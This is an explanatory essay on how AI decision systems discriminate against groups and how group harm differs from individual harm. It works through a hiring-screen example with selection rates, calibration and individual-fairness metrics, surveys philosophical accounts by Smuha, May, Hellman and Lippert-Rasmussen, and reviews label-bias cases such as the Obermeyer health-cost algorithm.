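# How AI systems discriminate against groups, and how group harm differs from individual harm

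## What it means for an AI system to discriminate against a group

An AI system discriminates against a group when it makes a decision, or helps a person make one, that without justification treats people who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability worse than others or gives them worse results. Researchers often call this algorithmic discrimination. NIST, the US government's standards agency, gives school admissions, bank loans and rental applications as examples of decisions that AI can affect. AI is now routinely used in lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has published a framework for examining how banks use AI, and OCC (2026) lists credit decisions first among those uses.

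An AI system can discriminate against a group without anyone intending it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for organisations that build or use AI, describes three types of bias in its chapter on trustworthiness, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reproduces in plain text. Systemic bias is present in data, in organisations and in the wider society. Computational and statistical bias often results from samples that do not represent the population. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people read a system's output and fill in what is missing. Each can occur "in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent".

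### From past records to a decision

NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition is broad, but many of the systems used to make decisions about people share one basic design, which a hiring tool illustrates well.

An employer that receives more applications than its staff can read might use a model to screen them. The model's developer starts with records of earlier applicants' qualifications and work history, along with some information about how those who were hired turned out. From these records the developer picks a target label, which the model will learn to predict. The employer wants to know who will be good at the job, but nobody recorded that, so the label has to be something on file, such as "still here after a year" or "rated above average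 by a manager". A training procedure then adjusts the model to make its predictions match the old labels as closely as it can.

The model gives each new application a score, say 0.62, often meant as a 62% chance that the label will come true for this person. The employer sets a threshold, say 0.70, interviews applicants who score at or above it, and sends the rest a rejection email. Some employers take the top 50 scores instead, so the threshold depends on how the other applicants score.

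People make choices throughout this process, none of which requires mentioning race or sex. A developer can delete both from the records and still leave in a proxy, which is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about group membership.

A newer design does not use the employer's own records. A software firm takes a general-purpose model, which another company has trained for many uses, and instructs it to grade each application against the job description. The process still involves a score or ranking, a cut-off and a decision, but several organisations now share the work. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts NIST's guidance to such models, distinguishes the "upstream" developer of the general model from the "downstream" developer who turns it into a product. NIST warns that an organisation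 deploying a pre-trained model may not recognise that its own use carries different risks from those the original developer considered. For example, the upstream company may have tested its model for offensive language but not examined how it ranks CVs.

### Protected groups and sub-groups

A protected group is defined by a characteristic listed in discrimination law, such as sex or disability. A sub-group is any part of the population that a system affects, whether or not the law lists it. Older Black women are a sub-group, and so are night-shift workers. They might pay more for car insurance because of their hours, according to *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. The chart has a category for practices that are typically legal but still strike people as unfair.

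Overlapping groups need separate attention because a system can treat women and Black people acceptably on average but still treat Black women badly. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed method for assessing AI systems before harm occurs, includes a questionnaire item on systems that perform differently for different groups in harmful ways, "including for intersectional groups where vulnerable or protected characteristics converge". The assessor rates how likely the harm is and how grave it would be, with "catastrophic" as the highest level of gravity.

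The people an AI system puts at risk are often not its users. NIST makes this point about communities and sub-groups in general. In hiring, for example, the employer uses the tool, and an applicant may not know it exists.

Discrimination law distinguishes two ways of wronging a protected group. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in US law, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples is a hiring tool that automatically excludes candidates by birth year. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The chart has an example that could qualify, in which an employer filters candidates by how close they live to work and ends up excluding people of colour. Whether it qualifies depends partly on the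 employer's reason for the filter. A fire station that needs volunteers within five minutes' drive has a reason that an accounting firm probably lacks. Courts have their own tests for weighing such reasons.

### A thousand applicants

A screening tool scores 1,000 job applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. It advances 160 from A and 28 from B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 160/800 = 20% for A and 28/200 = 14% for B. The gap is six percentage points, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.14/0.20 = 0.70. At A's selection rate, 40 applicants from B would have advanced, 12 more than did. These figures don't show which of the 172 rejected applicants from B those 12 would have been.

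The gap between 20% and 14% is a disparity, which is a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause and whether or not it is wrong. Calling it discrimination takes a further argument, because the same ratio of 0.70 could have different causes. Fewer of B's applicants may have experience that the job needs, or the tool may reward experience that the job does not need and that B's applicants have had less chance to get.

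Selection rates require only a list of decisions. Two other common measures also require knowing what happened afterwards, or what would have happened.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags as having it. If a bank's fraud detector flags 50 out of 1,000 honest customers, its false positive rate is 5%. A false positive can hurt or help the person, depending on what the system predicts. An honest customer flagged for fraud may lose access to an account, while a weak job applicant whom a hiring tool marks as strong gets an interview.

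Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome. Scores can be calibrated for a whole population but badly off for one group within it, so people often require calibration within each group: P(outcome | score = s, group = g) = s for every score s and group g.

A tool can meet that requirement and still produce the 0.70 ratio. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the screening tool gives only two scores, 75% and 25%, that it advances everyone with the higher score, and that it is exactly calibrated in both groups. The figures then come out like this:

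| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Advanced by the tool | 160 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 14% |
| Advanced, and would do the job well | 120 (75% of 160) | 21 (75% of 28) |
| Rejected, but would have done the job well | 160 (25% of 640) | 43 (25% of 172) |
| All who would do the job well | 280 (35% of applicants) | 64 (32% of applicants) |
| Share of these whom the tool advances | 43% | 33% |
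| False positive rate | 40 of 520, or 7.7% | 7 of 136, or 5.1% |

The employer can truthfully say that a score of 75% means the same thing for both groups, but an applicant from B can truthfully object that people who would do the job well get through less often if they come from B. The two groups contain nearly the same share of good applicants, 35% and 32%, but differ more in the share of those applicants the tool finds. Weak applicants from B also get through less often, so B has a lower false positive rate.

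NIST lists false positive and false negative rates among the measures of accuracy that organisations should consider, and says they may break results down by segments of the data. A false negative here is a good applicant whom the tool rejects. NIST does not pick one measure as the test of fairness, which it calls "complex and difficult to define". It also warns that a system with fairly balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A blind applicant who cannot get through the online form is not among the 1,000, so none of the rates in the table would reflect the problem.

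### Withheld opportunities, worse service and demeaning portrayal

The applicants in the example could miss out on a job. AI systems can also leave a group worse off when nobody has applied for anything.

In the familiar case, an AI system withholds resources or opportunities from a group, such as jobs, housing, school places or credit. Microsoft's *Types of harm*, guidance for software developers, describes credit discrimination as denying people financial products for "characteristics unrelated to economic merit". A system can also discriminate in how it allocates burdens. The Future of Privacy Forum includes software that directs more policing to minority neighbourhoods, which most residents would rather not have.

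Worse service quality means that a product is open to everyone but works less well for some. The same chart lists a skin-cancer detector that is less accurate for patients with darker skin, and a system that fails to detect pedestrians because of their skin colour. If a clinic uses the detector on every patient, a comparison of who received the service would show no gap. The disparity is in the error rates, and a patient with a wrong reading cannot tell from that reading alone whether skin colour contributed to the error.

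Demeaning portrayal, which researchers usually call representational harm, concerns how a system depicts people. *List of Harms*, a catalogue of fairness problems with examples, includes a search engine that returns only pictures of men for "CEO" and an image tagger that labels a photo of Black people as an animal. A single output is enough to show that the tagger's label is insulting, but a tester has to collect many search results to detect the stereotype, because one picture of a male chief executive is not an insult.

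AI systems can also portray groups badly by leaving people out or misclassifying them. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the erasure of social groups and an image classifier that assigns people to a group they do not belong to, without their knowledge or consent. The paper argues that regulators should treat these harms as serious, not as a "minimal" risk, and that people in privileged positions may never have experienced them. The severity of these harms is harder to establish than that of lost jobs, because there is no pool of applicants to count.

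The categories overlap. For example, a missed cancer is a failure of service that leads to withheld treatment. Some cases fit none of the categories well. *List of Harms* describes an indigenous reservation whose residents underwent intense biomedical data collection without any significant improvement in the community's health.

### Group harm in the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's web page for the framework, gives its release date as 26 January 2023 and describes it as voluntary. The framework's text names individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet as things that AI can harm. The more specific list is in its first figure, which NIST published as an image. lmodel's *Enum*, part of an unofficial machine-readable version of the framework, transcribes the portion on harm to people:

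- Individual: harm to a person's civil liberties, rights, physical or psychological safety, or economic opportunity.
- Group or community: "Harm to a group such as discrimination against a population sub-group."
- Societal: harm to democratic participation or educational access.

Harm to organisations and harm to ecosystems stand beside harm to people at the level above, as lmodel's *Subset* records.

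NIST lists discrimination under harm to groups and uses the term "sub-group", which is broader than any statute's list of protected characteristics. The entries are examples, though, and they overlap. A rejected applicant from group B has lost an economic opportunity, which NIST lists as an individual harm, while the gap between 14% and 20% belongs under group harm. Biased school admissions could fall under all three categories. The figure leaves open whether the group harm is more than the sum of the individual harms.

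Later guidance has kept the division between harms to individuals, groups and society. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* lists foreseeable impacts on each separately. It includes "correlated bias and discrimination" among the factors that can make a harm severe or catastrophic, because risks to individuals or groups can become severe when they accumulate or are correlated across many people. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "harmful bias and homogenization" as one of twelve risks and recommends continuous monitoring for effects on sub-populations. Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* objects that the recommended actions on bias are less specific in the final version than in the public draft.

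It is not known whether the framework will keep the group category. NIST is revising the framework, and notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told the agency to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Discrimination is not on that list, but an editor could read "diversity, equity and inclusion" broadly enough to include it. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026. NIST's topic page on AI, renamed *Super intelligence* (2017) and last modified in September 2026, still links to the framework under its old name. Because the framework is voluntary, dropping the category would not by itself change anyone's legal duties, but it would remove discrimination against sub-groups from a list of harms that organisations consult when they decide what to test for.

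## How harm to a group differs from harm to an individual

### Twelve people among 172

The screening tool described earlier advanced 28 of group B's 200 applicants, 12 fewer than it would have advanced at group A's selection rate of 20%. Suppose the two groups have the same distribution of ability. If an applicant from B knows only that she is one of the 172 the tool rejected, the chance that she is among the 12 who lost an interview is 12/172, or about 7%.

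She cannot show that the tool harmed her, since the odds are about 13 to 1 against it, but the pattern is evidence that it harmed someone. In a single round of hiring that evidence is moderate, because luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. If the same rates persist over ten rounds, the shortfall grows to 120 people among 1,720, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The chance that the tool harmed her is still 7%. More data can make the claim about the group almost certain without strengthening any one person's claim.

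One can also measure the loss in advance, as a lower chance of an interview. Someone who knew only their group would have given each of the 200 a 14% chance instead of 20%, and six percentage points across 200 people is again 12 interviews. Counted this way, the 28 who advanced also faced worse odds, though they lost nothing in the end.

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) base a definition on this contrast in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* They argue that unfairness to an individual can always be proved by how a small set of people were treated. For example, a rejected student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades, and those two decisions prove the unfairness regardless of how everyone else was treated. Unequal selection rates can't be proved this way, because further decisions can remove the disparity. If 15 more applicants from B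 were added to the original 1,000 and the tool advanced all of them, B's rate would become 43 out of 215, or 20%, and the disparity would be gone, although none of the original decisions had changed.

### Collective harm as a sum

NIST's list of harms left open whether harm to a group is more than the sum of the harms to its members. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues that it is not. Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. A biased face recognition system does individual harm when it leads to discrimination against an identifiable person of colour. It does collective harm to the people of colour subjected to it, who may be strangers who share only their skin colour, and this harm is "the sum of harms suffered by individual members". Smuha treats societal harm as separate, because everyone,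 including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

The 12 missing interviews can fit this scheme, because B's collective harm can be a sum of individual harms even if we don't know who suffered them. However, Smuha describes individual harm as falling on "an identifiable individual", and here nobody can identify the individuals. The scheme still works if "identifiable" means only that a particular person lost something, whether or not anyone can find out who.

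Smuha is mostly concerned with societal harm, which leaves no individual with an obvious claim to bring. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, finds a similar gap in EU rules. Lawful AI systems can gradually change a population's behaviour through ranking and nudging, without any single incident for a regulator to act on.

### Accounts that find something more

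Some groups can suffer a loss that no particular member suffers. Daniel Hausman's *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007) distinguishes harms that individuals suffer because they belong to a group from harms to "structured" groups, which have a continuing existence, an organisation and interests of their own. A genetic study that links a tribe to a disease might cause individual members to lose their insurance. It might also weaken the tribe's government in a land dispute, which would harm the tribe as an institution. Hausman's *Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (2008) adds a distinction between harms from the research process and harms from its outcome, and concludes that consulting the community is justified for only some kinds of harm. The concern has since spread to AI. *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric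 Research* (2025) examines whether the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects research subjects, should change to protect group interests.

Most groups in discrimination cases have no such structure. Women or people over 50 who apply to an employer, for example, have no council or treasury. Their harm is of the first kind in Hausman's distinction, which is compatible with Smuha's view of group harm as a sum of individual harms.

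The American philosopher Larry May argued that for unstructured groups too, harm to the group is more than the sum of harms to its members. Levin (1989), in a hostile review of May's *The Morality of Groups*, quotes May's definition of groups as "individuals in relationships". People in a group act, think and suffer in ways they would not alone, and May thinks this is enough to make their relationships real in their own right. He objects that an "additive, or cumulative, account" of sex discrimination underrates the links between harms to different women. On this view, a woman whom no employer has turned away is still worse off, because she would have been turned away if she had been in the position of the women who were.

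Levin replies that, by that reasoning, a flowerpot that lands on Mr X harms every pedestrian it would have hit in his place. This is a good reply if the argument rests only on who would have been harmed. It is weaker when a hiring tool stays in use, because the tool keeps marking people down for a trait they share. Women who learn that it marks women down face a real chance of the same treatment, and some of them will not apply. Their loss is not counted among the 172 rejections. It is a loss to individuals, but explaining how it happened requires mentioning the group.

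Levin also doubts that the dispute has a fixed subject, because what counts as a property of the whole depends on which properties are assigned to the parts. Water is liquid at 100 degrees Fahrenheit while hydrogen and oxygen are gases, so its liquidity seems to be a property that the parts lack. But if "forms a liquid when combined with oxygen" is listed as a property of hydrogen, the properties of the parts account for the liquidity. Similarly, "belongs to a group that the tool marks down" can be a fact about one applicant. Much of the disagreement between May and Levin is about how to classify such properties, which doesn't affect whether the tool should stay in use.

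May names three relationships that expose a group to harm as a group: a shared consciousness, close personal ties confined to the group, and a distinctive cultural heritage. Levin denies that women have these relationships, and night-shift workers have them even less. May's account is therefore of little help for sub-groups whose members may not know that a model treats them alike.

A milder addition to the sum of individual harms takes their context into account. Smuha cites a 1995 work by the philosopher Thomas Simon to support the point that no setback happens in isolation from its social, historical and political context. That context can change how large each harm is. A job rejection, for example, does more harm when other employers are turning the same people away.

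*Social groups and normative individualism* accepts normative individualism, roughly the view that only individuals ultimately matter, as a claim about the foundations of ethics. But it denies that moral theory and practice must always be individualist too, because groups have causal properties that bear on the future. Suppose an employer is choosing a hiring tool to use for the next ten years. Some of the people the tool will reject are still at school and nobody could list them, but the employer can already know that members of B will do worse.

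### Demeaning treatment and compounded injustice

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has defended two accounts of why discrimination is wrong that do not depend on adding up losses. The earlier one holds that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people by marking them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans depends on history and the group's standing, so separating pupils by race differs from separating them by surname even if the classrooms are equally good. Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* classes this as an expressivist view, on which discrimination subordinates people by demeaning them. The account fits the image tagger that labelled Black people with the name of an animal, which insulted them without causing any other loss. It fits the screening tool less easily, because it is hard to say what a gap between 14% and 20% expresses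 if nobody has noticed it.

The second account fits data-driven decisions better. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, revives a US appeals court's reasoning in a 1969 case about a seniority system at a paper company. The system effectively kept Black workers out of the better-paid jobs by rewarding experience that earlier segregation had denied them. The court held that an employer discriminates if it adopts a system that "carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present" more than safety and efficiency require. Hellman generalises this into a duty to avoid compounding injustice.

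In a draft of *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that people and institutions are constrained from compounding an injustice that someone has already suffered, even if others committed it. The draft distinguishes this constraint from a duty to build a fairer future and from a duty to compensate victims. The published version (Hellman, 2021) treats the constraint as a reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh, and describes two ways past injustice can affect data. Sometimes it makes the data inaccurate, as when biased managers gave good workers low ratings. A more accurate model then also avoids compounding the injustice. In other cases the data are accurate because the injustice did lasting damage. A person whom a bad segregated school left without qualifications really is less qualified, and a more accurate model will more reliably identify her as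 such.

If the groups are equally qualified, the screening tool can involve only the inaccurate kind. Hellman's account then explains why it matters if, for example, managers used to underrate group B. But on that account the victims are the individuals who suffer the injustice a second time, rather than B itself, even when their employer cannot tell who they are.

### A rival that counts only people

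In the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's theory, group harm is not a separate kind of harm. On his harm-based account, when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. The 12 missing interviews fit this account because they left twelve people worse off, and not knowing who those people are does not make their loss smaller.

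Whether the tool did harm then depends on what it is compared with. The 12 are worse off than they would have been with a tool that advanced 20% of both groups. But if the recruiter who did the job before the tool had advanced only 20 applicants from B, then the tool made B better off by eight interviews. The harm-based account needs some way, beyond the numbers, to choose between these baselines. It also needs a way to decide how long after the rejection to assess harm, since a rejected applicant may find a better job a month later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* handles such cases with a distinction it credits to Lippert-Rasmussen, between a local disadvantage, such as losing this job, and a global one, which lowers a person's well-being overall.

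In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses the focus on individuals to argue against the idea that a group disadvantage is unjust in itself. One argument is that a disadvantage over one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. Another is that justice concerns individuals, while indirect discrimination compares group averages and ignores how harms and benefits are distributed within each group. The third is that indirect discrimination could always be unjust only if strict equality were the right theory of justice, and strict equality faces the levelling-down objection. For example, the employer could close the gap by rejecting 48 more applicants from A, which would lower A's rate to B's 14% without getting anyone in B an interview.

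The levelling-down case shows that closing a gap is not always an improvement. The original complaint remains, since B's applicants wanted interviews, not fewer interviews for A. The argument from overall justice is harder to use in practice, because an employer would have to know that B's members do well enough elsewhere to make up for what they lose here. For groups with a history of exclusion, the evidence usually suggests that they do not.

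### Similar decisions for similar people

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed the best-known definition of individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of the decision should get similar decisions. Group fairness compares rates between groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires equal selection rates.

Dwork and colleagues thought parity between groups was too weak to protect individuals. A firm could satisfy parity by interviewing enough minority candidates, but take no care to pick strong ones, and then cite their poor results as a reason to stop interviewing them.

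Their own condition needs two measurements. One is a distance d(x, y), between 0 and 1, for how different two people are with respect to the task. The other is a distance D between the chances M(x) and M(y) that the system gives them. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher 2021) gives an example in which two college applicants have nearly the same grades and test scores, so the distance between them is 0.01. The system gives one a score of 0.9 and the other, who is from a poorer family, a score of 0.7. The difference of 0.2 far exceeds 0.01, so the system violates the condition.

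The formula uses chances because a fixed cut-off can give opposite results to applicants who barely differ, such as those scoring 0.69 and 0.71 when the cut-off is 0.70. To meet the condition literally, an employer would have to run a lottery in which an applicant's odds rise gradually with their score.

A system can meet the condition and still produce the whole disparity between A and B. Suppose that 90% of A's applicants and 60% of B's have had unbroken careers. The employer's metric puts people with the same kind of career at distance 0, and an unbroken career at distance 0.2 from one with a break. The tool gives everyone with an unbroken career a 22% chance of an interview and everyone else 2%. No pair violates the condition. On average the selection rates come out as

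- A: 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 2% = 20%
- B: 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 2% = 14%

Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest such a gap can get is the earthmover distance between the groups. This distance is the least shifting needed to make one group's profile match the other's, measured as the share of people moved times how far they move. Here 30% of B would have to move a distance of 0.2, so the limit is 0.06, which equals the six-point gap.

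Dwork and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 with a minority of 100, in which 90 people from the minority and 90 from the majority have low credit scores. A lender who shows its better loan offer to people with high scores and a weaker one to everyone else treats similar people alike, but the better offer reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. They grant that this seems fair in one way, since the better offer goes to people better able to repay. They also point out that a hostile lender could replace the weaker offer with an insulting one to drive away most of the minority while keeping most of the majority.

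In the hiring example, though, A and B are equally able. A metric that measured only ability would put the earthmover distance at zero, and the condition would require equal selection rates. The tool passes only because someone chose a metric that treats people with a career break as different from people without one. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) proves a related result for systems that predict scores, showing that individual fairness can be manipulated, and argues that it demands very little under some choices of features and metric.

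### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Many computer scientists treat individual and group fairness as conflicting goals and look for the best trade-off. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes the kind of case they have in mind, in which an employer adjusts a model that favours men, and a man who misses out on an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Individual fairness to him seems to conflict with group fairness to the women.

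Binns argues that the two sides share the same principles but disagree because of unstated moral and factual assumptions about the decision at hand. "Treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities count, and that depends on which disadvantages they think people should have to bear. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that hardship has lowered one group's scores on the SAT, the US college admission test, by an average of 100 points. The panel could aim for equal admission rates, or it could adjust its similarity metric so that a 1500 from that group counts as similar to a 1600 from the other. If it instead concludes that the gap comes from free choices, it has no reason to do either. Dwork and colleagues had already allowed for such adjusted metrics, reasoning that unequal access to resources can leave potential undeveloped.

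Binns argues that no model judges each person on her own merits. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it judges each person as a member of a very small group. This is a reply to people who favour individual fairness because it seems to judge each person on her own merits.

The argument works for equally qualified groups, where a correct metric leaves no trade-off. It is less complete where hardship varies within a group. The 100 points are an average, so an applicant whose parents paid for tutoring gets as many as one who worked nights. A panel that knows only each applicant's group cannot do better, but an applicant from the other group who also worked nights still has a valid complaint, even if everyone agrees about the averages.

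Fleisher accepts that individual fairness is useful but denies that it defines fairness. A system that rejects every college applicant satisfies individual fairness because it treats everyone the same, yet capable applicants can still complain. Fleisher thinks "unfair" seems the right word for their complaint, though one might object that the system is only unjust or bad. Fleisher adds that a notion of fairness that permits such a system would do little to make machine learning more ethical.

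Some researchers want to learn the metric from human judges, on the theory that errors average out over a large panel. This works for random errors but not for a prejudice that the judges share. The metric also cannot be neutral. Fleisher compares a university whose model prefers white applicants, because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed, with one whose model adds points to Black applicants' test scores. Each can satisfy the condition with a suitable metric. Telling the two apart requires a prior judgement about fairness, so the condition cannot supply that judgement. Defenders can say that gathering many such judgements in one place and applying them consistently still helps, and Fleisher finds this promising.

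Fleisher's last objection is that some values cannot be measured on one scale. A committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Their grades and SAT scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot choose. If being undecided means that the two are equally far from the ideal student, a metric would have to place Claire at the same distance as Bridget both before and after the retake, and also closer to the ideal after it, which is impossible. A developer might answer that 20 points is within the tolerance of any workable metric, which makes this the least pressing of the objections for ordinary screening.

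Fleisher recommends using individual and group measures together. Ben-David and colleagues suggest doing this by measuring how often members of each group can point to a comparison that proves mistreatment. In the career-break example, with a metric based on ability, everyone with a break can do so. That is 80 people in each group, but they make up 40% of B and only 10% of A. Each can show that she had a 2% chance of an interview while an equally able person had a 22% chance. This proves unfair treatment, but it doesn't prove that she lost an interview because of it. If a fair lottery would have given everyone a 20% chance, the probability that a rejected applicant with a break would have got an interview under it is only about 18%.

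### What turns a disparity into discrimination

A disparity in selection rates does not by itself wrong anyone, since it can come from luck or from a real difference in ability. But people can be wronged even when nobody can identify them. If a clerk steals from 12 of a bank's 172 accounts and burns the records, 12 customers have been robbed, although each of the 172 can show only a 7% chance of being among them. Something beyond the disparity must still establish that a wrong occurred. In the hiring example, the assumption of equal ability established it, but in real disputes the parties usually disagree about whether ability is equal.

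The Stanford Encyclopedia's generic definition also requires that discrimination disadvantage someone because of a trait she has. "Because" can refer to a motive or a cause. If it refers to a motive, an employer who requires a high-school diploma without considering race does not discriminate, even where fewer Black people have finished school. If it refers to a cause, the diploma rule may count as discrimination. Only the causal reading helps much in assessing a model that nobody built with race or sex in mind.

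It is also hard to tell whether a trait caused a decision. The usual test is to imagine the person without the trait and see whether the result changes. Suppose the tool rejects a woman over a career break. It would also reject a man with the same break. But the career she would probably have had as a man may not include the break, so the result may change. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that choosing what to hold fixed already assumes an answer to whether the tool rejected the woman because of her sex.

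Standard accounts of discrimination also require the group to be socially salient, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. This means that membership shapes how people deal with one another in many important settings, as it does with race and religion but not with toenail length. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson disputes this requirement. If the requirement is correct, the same gap of 14% to 20% against people with short surnames would not be discrimination, though it would still be a defect in the tool and a misfortune for 12 people.

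The remaining question is whether the employer can justify the disparity. Suppose group B is women. If career breaks have no bearing on the work, the employer cannot justify the 12 lost interviews, and the disparity counts as indirect discrimination. If breaks do predict poorer performance in this job, the groups are no longer equally qualified in the employer's sense, and the theories assess the case differently. Lippert-Rasmussen would weigh what the rejected women lose against what others gain. Hellman would also ask why the women took the breaks, because an employer adds to an injustice if it penalises a woman for a gap that began when another firm unlawfully dismissed her for being pregnant.

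## How neutral-looking rules produce unequal outcomes

A hiring rule that penalizes career breaks can lower women's chances of getting a job without mentioning sex. Predictive models contain many such rules, usually learned from old records rather than written by anyone. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an influential early article on this problem in US employment law, argues that such discrimination is almost always an unintended result of how people build and use a model, so its source is hard to find and to explain to a court. Researchers have since measured several of the effects it describes.

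### Choosing what to predict

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst (2015) noted that reasonable people would define a "good" worker in different ways, each of which can affect protected groups differently. For example, a firm that predicts who will stay longest may end up favouring people who live nearby.

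The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from US health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared one widely used algorithm's scores with patients' medical and billing records at a large academic hospital. Their sample from 2013 to 2015 contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred others above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

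The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at any given score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were more severe.

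The health system spends an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but costs also depend on whether patients can get to a clinic, take time off work and trust the doctor, and on how the doctor treats them. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how much care Black patients need.

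Comparing selection rates would not have revealed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The algorithm therefore selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of White patients, but that was still too few given how much sicker they were.

It is less clear how many more Black patients the programme should have selected. Obermeyer and colleagues report that removing the disparity would raise the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation, though people often quote it as the effect of correcting the algorithm. The researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They could do this because they already knew how ill everyone had turned out to be, which a model in use has to predict.

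They also trained new models on the hospital's data, without race, and changed only the label. These results are a better guide to what a developer could achieve:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
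| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked as highest-risk, and those ranked highest accounted for more of the total illness but less of the total cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

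Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the manufacturer, Optum, publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many other kinds of data to select patients. The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial check of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The doctors' extra information had therefore corrected very little, at least at this hospital.

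Later work has mostly supported the finding. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released and found that cost misrepresents illness to different degrees in patients inside and outside the programme, but concluded that this probably does not affect the main results. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) applied the same definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no sign of bias. Milliman has an interest in that result, but the original study does not imply that every risk score has this problem.

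### Labels that record past treatment

The cost data were accurate but measured the wrong thing. Other labels record human judgements, which may have been prejudiced. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will score such graduates lower.

Arrest records combine both problems, because an arrest depends on what a person did and on where the police were looking. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) showed that giving a model more information can then make it worse. Suppose Anna and Beth have two past arrests each. Anna lives where the police catch half of all offences, so she has probably committed four. Beth lives where they catch a fifth, so she has probably committed ten. Suppose also that the average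 in both places is five, and that a person's future offending tends to fall halfway between their past total and that average. Anna can then be expected to commit 4.5 more offences and be arrested for 2.25 of them, while Beth can be expected to commit 7.5 and be arrested for 1.5. A model that knows their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for Anna, and a judge who reads the score as a measure of danger will detain her instead of Beth, who is likely to commit more offences. Without the neighbourhoods, the model would score them the same.

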